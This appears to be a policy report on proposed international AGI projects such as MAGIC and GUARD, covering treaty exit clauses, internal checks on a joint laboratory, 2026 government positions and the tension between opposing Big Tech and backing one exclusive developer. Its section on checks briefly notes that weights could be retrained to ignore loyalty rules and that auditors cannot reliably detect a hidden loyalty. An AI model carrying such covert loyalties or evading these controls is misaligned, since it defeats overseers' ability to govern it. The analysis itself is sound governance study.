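Different rules for stopping and starting would make sense. If a few members could halt a training run but a large majority had to approve one, the project would tend to err on the side of delay. MacAskill's full proposal roughly does this, since one founder can shut the data centres and six must agree to deploy a model.

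### Leaving the project

Members would also want to know how they could leave. Finke surveyed earlier agreements on weapons and the environment, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found that none had specific criteria for ending the agreement once it had achieved its goal. Their exit clauses are mostly for members that want to leave early. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited defences against nuclear missiles. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many of the other members still don't accept that it has. Japan ended the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the size of warships, under a clause that let any member end the treaty for everyone with two years' notice.

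Finke recommends that an agreement between China and the NATO countries to cap training compute should initially last five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out when it was safe to raise the cap. If members could not agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or end it. A member could leave with four months' notice if something extraordinary happened, such as a country outside the agreement catching up. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so a member that saw an outsider start building could leave in time to stay ahead.

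This seems fair to members worried about outsiders, but it also helps a member that simply wants to race. That member could refuse every proposed condition for five years, then refuse the extension and let the cap expire. Finke suggests that agreement from a chosen subset of members could be enough, which would help unless the country that wanted to race was the United States or China. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider could build frontier AI.

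Leaving a joint laboratory is more dangerous than leaving a cap on training, because the departing country regains not only its freedom to train but also scientists who know the laboratory's methods, and perhaps the data centres on its territory. After giving four months' notice, the United States could leave MacAskill's project with half of the project's compute and much of its staff.

Omitting an exit clause from the treaty would not stop members from leaving. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member cannot withdraw from such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Lawyers could argue for years about how this rule applies to an AI project, and a government that already controlled the best AI in the world probably wouldn't wait for the question to be settled before withdrawing.

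### Checks inside the project

The most technical check is to divide control of the models. Under MacAskill's scheme, six of the nine founders would have to cooperate to unlock the weights, so the Five Eyes countries would need only one other founder. Any four founders could also lock everyone out by refusing, perhaps when members needed the model to defend against a cyberattack. The company that trained the model would have had the unencrypted weights, so a disloyal employee might already have copied them.

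Spreading compute across countries has a similar weakness. Under MacAskill's proposal, the other eight founders would host half of the data centres, an average of about 6% each. They would all have to act together, and quickly, to balance the American half. The switches partly reduce this weakness by letting each leader shut down every site. But if hospitals and power grids in all nine countries came to depend on the project's models, using a switch would do enormous damage at home. A leader might hesitate too long, or threaten to use it to win an unrelated dispute.

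Separate risk monitors are meant to keep people who are in a hurry from judging their own work. Hastings-Woodhouse designed such checks for an American government project. One team would manage the risks, and another would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. A board of technical experts would have the legal power to reject a new training run. Either technical staff or the leadership could call an emergency pause. Staff who objected to a decision could have a representative argue their case anonymously.

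Hastings-Woodhouse also wants warnings to reach the top quickly, citing CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, it cut the time for a message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An international project could copy the system, but it would have to decide who would receive the messages and what would happen if nine leaders interpreted one differently. The American board would be harder to copy because its authority would come from Congress, and an international project has no equivalent legislature. Governments would appoint the members, and those that had paid for a fast project could appoint people who would approve one.

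*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to an international version. It would keep the joint laboratory separate from a council, a commission, an agency and a dispute-settlement body. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the laboratory would develop systems too risky for anyone else, but even it could not cross a higher threshold, for "unacceptable" risk, until adequate controls existed. That is better than letting the laboratory decide when to stop. However, the outside bodies would depend on the laboratory for nearly everything they knew about its systems, and would compete with it for the same few experts.

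Member countries would know more about the project if their own scientists and inspectors had access to it. They could also watch one another, but a government that wanted to steal the model weights would have an easy way to get someone into the building. The risk of theft is one reason MAGIC would restrict who takes part in its most advanced research. A country with nobody inside would have to rely on what the others told it.

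The remaining check is to limit what the project may do with its own systems. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the board set firm limits on the authority of AI that does research, with closer oversight as it speeds up the work. MacAskill's draft would require rules that stop the AI from being loyal to one country or person. These limits address the seizure of power most directly, because the danger begins with private use inside the project, before anyone releases a model. They are also the easiest to evade, because someone with access to the weights and a few chips could retrain a copy to ignore the rules, and auditors have no reliable way to find a carefully hidden loyalty. Auditors could at least require that several people approve every use of the strongest systems, and keep the records where the director could not delete them.

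These checks work better together. A director who wanted to take over might get past the board, but would also need compute that several governments monitored and a key that several governments held. Even together, the checks are much weaker against the American government, which in every US-led design would have the most compute, the most votes and the nearest soldiers.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

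Governments were still arguing about much smaller steps. In February the UN General Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel to study the risks of AI. The panel can't regulate anyone, yet the United States and Paraguay voted against it, while 117 countries voted in favour (Desmarais, 2026). All 193 UN members were invited to Geneva that summer for the first session of a global dialogue on AI governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* contrasts these meetings with two executive actions by the Trump administration, which favoured voluntary measures, security and rapid adoption.

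The Trump administration talks about AI mainly as a contest. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." The White House also placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *What does global governance of AI look like?*. These controls restrict foreigners' access to the models, so the government is far from sharing them with a consortium.

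China is more enthusiastic about international bodies, especially the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will be based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, signed an agreement to establish it on 16 July, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. China says the organization's purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance, which does not commit China to stop training models or to build them jointly. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an agreement to go slowly may be easier to reach than American rhetoric suggests, but China would also have less need of a joint project to end the race.

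Britain's proposal is the most relevant to superintelligence. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could bind the countries that matter most. But companies could satisfy all four parts and still compete at the frontier.

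If the compact led to a treaty, independent checks would probably be set up before a laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues propose a network of national AI safety institutes with the power to pause dangerous development. Several countries, including Britain and Japan, already have institutes that could join. Finke suggests starting even smaller, with a survey of American and Chinese experts on which risks they fear and which remedies they trust, and expects the first answers to be contradictory.

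No government appears to have endorsed an exclusive international project. The closest official proposal in the United States is the congressional commission's 2024 call for a new Manhattan Project, which would be purely national.

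## Whether opposition to Big Tech and support for one project are consistent

Some advocates who say a handful of AI companies have too much control would also give one organisation the sole right to develop frontier AI. People who want to spread that work more widely can fairly call this inconsistent. About seven developers now compete at the frontier, so a customer who dislikes one can switch, a researcher can join a rival, and an idea that one company rejects may find support at another. An exclusive project would remove these options and make it illegal for anyone else to develop frontier AI. By comparison, it has always been legal to build a rival search engine, even though Google has dominated internet search for two decades.

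### Konwinski's research commons

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, made much of this argument in a 2026 essay, *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that more capable AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he thinks this fear has led people to accept, almost without discussion, a "permissioned frontier", in which a few companies decide who works at the frontier, what research they may do and how much everyone else can see.

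Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy that could quietly make a model's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski was less troubled by the policy itself than by Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make.

The essay is about private companies and doesn't discuss an international project, but most of it applies even more strongly to MAGIC. A researcher whom Anthropic turns away can try OpenAI, while one whom MAGIC turned away would have no lawful alternative. The complaint that Anthropic assumed the right to decide who can use its systems, without being given it, applies less well, because governments would have given MAGIC that right.

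Konwinski bases his hopes on the history of the internet. Telephone and computer companies had good reason to make it a closed system, but a few engineers kept it open. Vint Cerf helped develop protocols that let separate networks communicate, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it. Thousands of companies then created products without asking permission. Konwinski also thinks openness makes technology safer, because medicine and aviation improved when outsiders could challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

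This argument is stronger for innovation than for catastrophe. Aviation engineers learned a great deal from crashes, but the advocates of a joint project fear that the first serious failure of a superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. A method that depends on correcting errors afterwards would be little help in that case. It is much better suited to today's models, whose failures people can usually survive and study.

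Konwinski proposes a research commons, a non-exclusive project in which academics and companies would work together in the public interest. It would need about as much compute as a frontier developer, access to the best models, and money from governments and philanthropists. It could not match the largest companies' budgets, but Konwinski hopes this limit would lead its researchers to designs and safety methods that the companies overlook. At a meeting called Open Frontier, he and others resolved to create it.

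An exclusive project might leave little room for the commons. MAGIC's training limit would stop developers there from training even another GPT-4, and a training run on the scale of Claude Mythos would take them years under the cap on data centres in A Narrow Path.

Hausenloy and colleagues mention a possible compromise in a footnote. In some versions of MAGIC, a "compute bank" would let outside researchers use MAGIC's chips remotely while it monitored their work. The researchers could study how models work internally, how to prove limits on a model's behaviour and how to align AI with human values. This would help academics who cannot afford enough compute, but it would also be a permissioned frontier in Konwinski's sense.

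### The AI Now Institute on companies and governments

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that criticises the technology industry, objects to the companies' power on broader grounds. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* argues that a few firms control the data, the compute and the routes to customers, so new companies depend on them. When the American government asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it. The institute sees this as a sign that even a leading AI start-up needs Big Tech's infrastructure to reach users. It wants governments to break up large companies and invest in public goods, so that people don't have to rely on private ones. Sarah Myers West, its co-executive director, was still warning about a handful of AI oligarchs in May 2026, on the podcast *Down With the AI Overlords*.

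The institute also warns that AI embeds corporate interests in the state, "and vice versa". In its introduction to an interview with West, for example, the publication Hard Reset accuses the American government and the largest AI firms of using exclusive procurement and land deals to keep power among a few players, and of justifying this by the need for the United States to stay competitive. For someone with this worry, moving frontier AI from companies to governments is not obviously an improvement, especially if the same companies would supply the project. The allied designs by Belfield and MacAskill would make this relationship between companies and governments permanent and put it in a treaty or a contract.

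However, Konwinski wants more people to build frontier AI, while AI Now says that fighting tech oligarchy requires rejecting the industry's current path of ever larger systems. AI Now is therefore closer to campaigners for a halt than to Konwinski. But it treats AGI as a myth that suits the companies, so it would probably see an international AGI project as an expensive mistake based on the companies' marketing.

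### What Miotti has written and signed about monopoly

Two passages in the MAGIC paper seem to support the charge of inconsistency. Hausenloy and colleagues first say that halting unchecked AGI development "requires monopolization of development in a centralized facility". Later, when explaining why countries would join, they complain of a "closed-door" situation in which "a small group of companies continue with fast-paced, unfettered development".

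The passages are compatible if we read the complaint in full. It is about secrecy, speed and a lack of restraint, and the sentences before it are about how developing countries struggle to control powerful technology corporations on their own. None of this implies that more companies should develop AI. Advocates could consistently want a small group to develop it, provided that group is slower, under public control and open to every country.

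MAGIC would fix only some of these faults, though. It would be slower and governed by a treaty, but it would also be a sealed site that might not share its most advanced research even with scientists from member countries. A Nigerian official who cannot find out what OpenAI is training might not be able to find out what MAGIC was training either.

*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that Miotti co-wrote in the same month, contrasts "a race between corporations" with "the world's only artificial general intelligence project". It promises that the project would give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. So in 2023 Miotti openly presented the monopoly as the remedy for what the companies were doing.

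*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which Miotti and ControlAI both signed, is harder to reconcile with this. It opposes AI monopolies that concentrate power and stifle innovation. The MAGIC paper calls for "a monopoly on the development of advanced AI models" and concedes that centralising safety research could limit innovation. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI also signed the declaration, although the Baruch Plan would have created an international monopoly.

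Any of several explanations would remove the contradiction. The declaration may condemn only monopolies that do the kinds of harm it lists, and its signatories may have had only commercial monopolies in mind. People also sign long declarations without agreeing with every line. Or Miotti may have changed his mind, since ControlAI no longer asks governments for a joint laboratory. Miotti should say which explanation applies.

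### Public ownership

Supporters of an exclusive project could reply that they object only to private companies having so much power. Most countries have one army and one system of courts, and few people want to open either to competition.

This reply fits some of what advocates say about profit and consent, but not all of it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* also opposes "unilateral" decrees by governments, so its signatories cannot treat public ownership as enough.

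Public owners can also have the same incentives as private ones. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the American government take 50% of the stock in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders share the senator's alarm about AI billionaires but prefer other remedies. They argue that a government that owned half of these companies would gain from their growth and so have reason to weaken regulations and suppress competition. They say that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns large stakes in oil companies, does not seem to have made those companies greener, and that the government's dependence on them has held back its climate policy.

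Their objection applies to any joint project that pays its member governments a profit, as MacAskill's would, but hardly to a sealed laboratory that sells nothing.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders would prefer a "public option", meaning AI models that public institutions develop to compete with private ones. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model that is well behind the best commercial systems but whose developers disclose much more about how they made it. They say they don't want to eliminate corporate AI. Opposition to Big Tech can therefore be a reason to support a public developer, but banning all other developers needs a separate argument about safety.

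### An exception to a ban

Another reply is that the project would be an exception to a ban rather than a business. For example, only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, are authorised to keep the smallpox virus. Nobody accuses them of running a monopoly, because the arrangement is meant to stop anyone else from keeping the virus.

This reply describes *A Narrow Path* quite well, because the paper puts prohibition first and the joint laboratory later, but it describes MAGIC less well. Hausenloy and colleagues write that their aim "is not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship", and they expect that MAGIC's later systems could automate much of the economy. An organisation that licensed those systems to member states would control more economic activity than any company in history. The reply holds while the project does research in a sealed building, but fails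 if the project achieves its main goal.

### Competition in narrow AI

MAGIC's ban would also leave narrow AI alone, so companies could still sell systems that read medical scans or detect fraud.

An exclusive project would not end competition in AI. But most of the money and influence that worry critics of Big Tech come from general systems and the computers that run them. Nvidia would still dominate chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft would still rent out most of the data centres. Enforcing the ban through cloud providers could even strengthen those three companies, because they would be responsible for policing customers who are also their competitors.

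The market for narrow systems might not stay open either, because MAGIC's own first products would be narrow scientific systems. A drug-design start-up would have to compete with an organisation that has the world's best researchers and gives its discoveries away to every member country. Patients would benefit, but investors might stop backing such start-ups. Later, a safe general system could probably read scans and detect fraud as well as specialised products do.

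### Sharing the benefits

A company's profits go to its shareholders, whereas MAGIC would divide its gains among countries. That addresses the objection that Big Tech concentrates wealth, but not the objection that it concentrates power, because a monopolist that pays everyone a generous dividend can still decide what to build and who can use it.

Governments could also share the wealth without a joint project. Schneier and Nathan Sanders would use taxes to spread the money and, separately, a public option to influence how companies develop AI. They mention Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal to tax the energy that data centres use.

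Hausenloy and colleagues cite TRIPS, the world trade agreement on intellectual property, as evidence that countries can share important technology fairly. They say it has let developing countries make medicines that richer countries invented. TRIPS is a strange example because it mainly obliges countries to protect patents, including patents on medicines. It also allows governments to license cheap copies, but poorer countries spent years during the worst of the AIDS epidemic arguing about when they could do so, until a 2001 declaration confirmed their right. If TRIPS is a guide to how MAGIC would share its discoveries, poorer members should have the terms of sharing put in writing before they join.

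### Work that governments already reserve for themselves

Private companies cannot lawfully build nuclear weapons for themselves, and hardly anyone thinks this gives governments an unfair monopoly. Supporters of a single project can argue that superintelligence should be treated the same way.

Nuclear weapons are a good precedent for excluding private developers but not for having only one developer. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and people who want fewer weapons have mostly tried to reduce the number of nuclear-armed countries and limit their arsenals rather than put all the weapons under one organisation. The Baruch Plan, the one serious attempt to put dangerous atomic work under a single authority, failed. Nuclear weapons also have no commercial market, while an advanced AI system could do profitable work in almost every industry.

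In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026), the AI researchers Asawa and Gonzalez point out another difference. They accept that publishing every detail of how to build a bomb would have been a mistake. But even when weapons work was secret, independent scientists understood the physics well enough to warn the public and challenge government policy. Asawa and Gonzalez think AI is already worse in this respect, because fewer and fewer people outside the companies know how the best systems work. They propose nonprofit institutions that would do frontier research, train independent experts and share knowledge without necessarily releasing models. Their proposal has much in common with that of Konwinski, whom they thank for comments on the essay.

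An exclusive project could worsen this shortage of independent experts. After ten years, nearly everyone who understood frontier AI would work for the project or have left it under a secrecy agreement. Governments could avoid this by letting some outside scientists examine the systems and publish their concerns, but this would increase the risk of leaks.

Supporters can also say that they do not oppose power that is under effective checks. This is a complete answer if the checks work, but the proposals leave most of these checks vague, and enforcing them may become impossible if the project succeeds.

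### Five complaints applied to a public project

The table applies the advocates' five main complaints about the companies to an exclusive project that governments own and run, such as MAGIC or GUARD.

| Complaint about the companies | Under the project | Why |
|---|---|---|
| They race and neglect safety | Mostly disappears | The project would have no lawful rivals, though a country outside the treaty could restart the race |
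| They put everyone at risk without consent | Partly remains | Governments would have agreed, but citizens might have had no vote on it and countries outside the treaty would have had no say |
| They spend heavily on lobbying and elections | Remains | Companies would still sell legal AI, chips and cloud services, and would lobby over where the limits fall |
| They keep the profits | Mostly disappears | Countries would share the gains, if they could agree on a formula |
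| They are too few and too large | Gets worse | One developer would replace about seven |

Safety advocates complain most often about racing, which a joint project would do the most to end, and the complaint it would make worse is the one they make least often. This is fairly good evidence that ControlAI's opposition to Big Tech and its support for a joint project come from a single concern. An anti-monopoly campaigner, however, may consider the companies' size and political influence the main problem. A joint project would leave one of that campaigner's complaints unanswered and make another worse.

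### A project that today's companies partly own

The results also depend on who builds the project. Suppose an exclusive project earns $100 billion a year. It pays $50 billion to Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Microsoft for chips and data centres, and $10 billion to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for the use of their staff and technology. It spends another $10 billion on everything else, leaving a profit of $30 billion. The six companies (Google DeepMind is part of Google) own 40% of the shares, which carry no votes, and governments own the rest.

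The companies would receive $60 billion for their work and another $12 billion as shareholders, while governments would receive $18 billion. The companies would get $72 of every $100 the project earned, though they would have no vote. Much of this would cover their costs, so their profits would be smaller.

The figures above are invented, but the arrangements come from real proposals. The *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* would give AI companies a share of revenue and long-term contracts in exchange for their staff and intellectual property. It would also give them access to its best systems, which would promote "market leadership", according to the proposal. Private investors would receive non-voting shares to limit their influence. The European laboratory in the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* would not ban anyone from developing frontier AI, and would get some of its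 core funding from private partners. About 41% of its estimated cost is for Nvidia chips, which shows how much of a public laboratory's money would go to suppliers.

Withholding votes would not remove the companies' influence. Suppose their contracts last five years. When governments ask for new bids, only the companies already working on the project will have recent experience of frontier development, because the ban will have kept everyone else out. They could then ask for almost any price. Today's developers have to worry about newcomers such as Moonshot, but the law would protect partners in an exclusive project from new competitors.

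This would make several of the complaints worse. The companies would stop racing one another, but governments earning $18 billion a year would have their own reason to approve new models quickly. The partners would lobby to keep the ban strict for outsiders and lenient for the project. Existing shareholders would still collect much of the wealth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* describes a plan that would rely on companies that investors around the world could buy into. A commenter on the paper objected that such a plan would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors. The commenter thought these people had increased the risk of human extinction and should not profit from it.

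Governments could avoid some of this by hiring the staff themselves and giving the companies no shares. In the example, the $10 billion would go directly to the staff, the companies would receive only the $50 billion for chips and data centres, and governments would keep the whole $30 billion profit. MAGIC's non-compete clauses would also stop scientists from taking the project's methods back to their former employers. But the project would still need Nvidia's chips. In *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024), the AI Now Institute asks whether Europe's dependence on a few dominant technology companies can be reversed at all.

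Someone could consistently support the part-owned version and criticise the companies for racing, but not for their profits and political influence, because the project would protect both by law.

### Contradiction and emphasis

Safety advocates have mostly said that a few private companies should not control superintelligence, which is consistent with wanting one treaty organisation to control it. They would contradict themselves if they said that nobody should have a monopoly on advanced AI but that MAGIC should. The declaration's principle on monopolies is the main statement that could be read as ruling out any monopoly, but it has other reasonable readings.

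But an advocate can be consistent and still give people the wrong idea. Critics who complain that an industry has too few companies usually want more. When Miotti says that "a handful of companies" are risking everyone's future, some listeners will assume he wants to spread control of AI more widely, although he once proposed a single facility with guards and biometric locks.

Max Tegmark complained, in Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, of "a small number of incredibly powerful companies" that want to build superintelligence. He would presumably be more alarmed if a hundred companies were trying, and the complaints about racing and consent would also be stronger. Only the complaint about size depends on there being few companies. In the other cases, the small number adds nothing to the argument, although it probably appeals to people who already dislike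 monopolies.

How misleading this is depends on what the advocates are asking for. ControlAI currently wants a ban on superintelligence, which would not give anyone a monopoly on building it. A supporter who joined because of the rhetoric about Big Tech would still get roughly what the campaign offers. It would be much worse if ControlAI won the ban with help from anti-monopoly groups and then proposed GUARD without having told them it might.

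MacAskill avoids the problem by being direct about centralisation. According to Forethought's proposal, most of the gains come from a project that has a "de facto or de jure monopoly" on AGI development and that also makes it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Other supporters of a joint project could be just as clear by saying that they want fewer frontier developers, under public control.

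Konwinski's language could also raise false hopes. A commons for the world's best researchers would spread frontier work across more institutions, but someone would still have to decide who got in, and most people would have no more access to it than they have to OpenAI's laboratories.

### How anti-monopoly groups have responded

No anti-monopoly organisation appears to have responded publicly to MAGIC or GUARD. This is not very surprising, since both proposals are obscure outside AI safety and ControlAI rarely mentions GUARD now. There is some indirect evidence of what these groups might think.

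Public Citizen, the Economic Security Project, the Demand Progress Education Fund and The Tech Oversight Project all signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* alongside ControlAI and Pause AI. So did the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute. They are willing to work with safety advocates on a ban, but the declaration opposes monopolies as well as calling for superintelligence to be prohibited for now, so their signatures don't show what they would think of an exclusive project. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, might find such a project hard to accept, since it added a note that the coalition still needed to work out how to ensure "competitive AI ecosystems".

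The AI Now Institute is not listed as a signatory. In its roadmap for action, it says that well-known accounts of AI risk, including existential risk, are often disconnected from people's material circumstances. It would rather campaign on wages, prices and data centres. A proposal to accept a monopoly in order to prevent extinction would probably not persuade it.

Critics of concentration don't automatically support public projects either. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future?* questions who will control the AI gigafactories that the European Union plans to support, and says the case for them reinforces the idea of an AI race. An exclusive project that included every country capable of racing would avoid the criticism about racing, but the question of control would be more serious.

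Public opinion is equally uncertain. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 69% of 1,004 likely American voters wanted to prevent AI monopolies and share the benefits broadly, while 16% preferred a statement that concentration is natural and that policy should not punish size. Some people may have chosen the first option mainly for the shared benefits. In the same poll, 69% wanted to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe. If everyone answered both questions, at least 38% of the voters took both positions.

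This large group is the natural audience for a campaign against both superintelligence and Big Tech. But the pollsters did not ask whether they would accept a single international developer. A pollster could find out by asking the same people to choose between one public project, several regulated companies and no frontier development.
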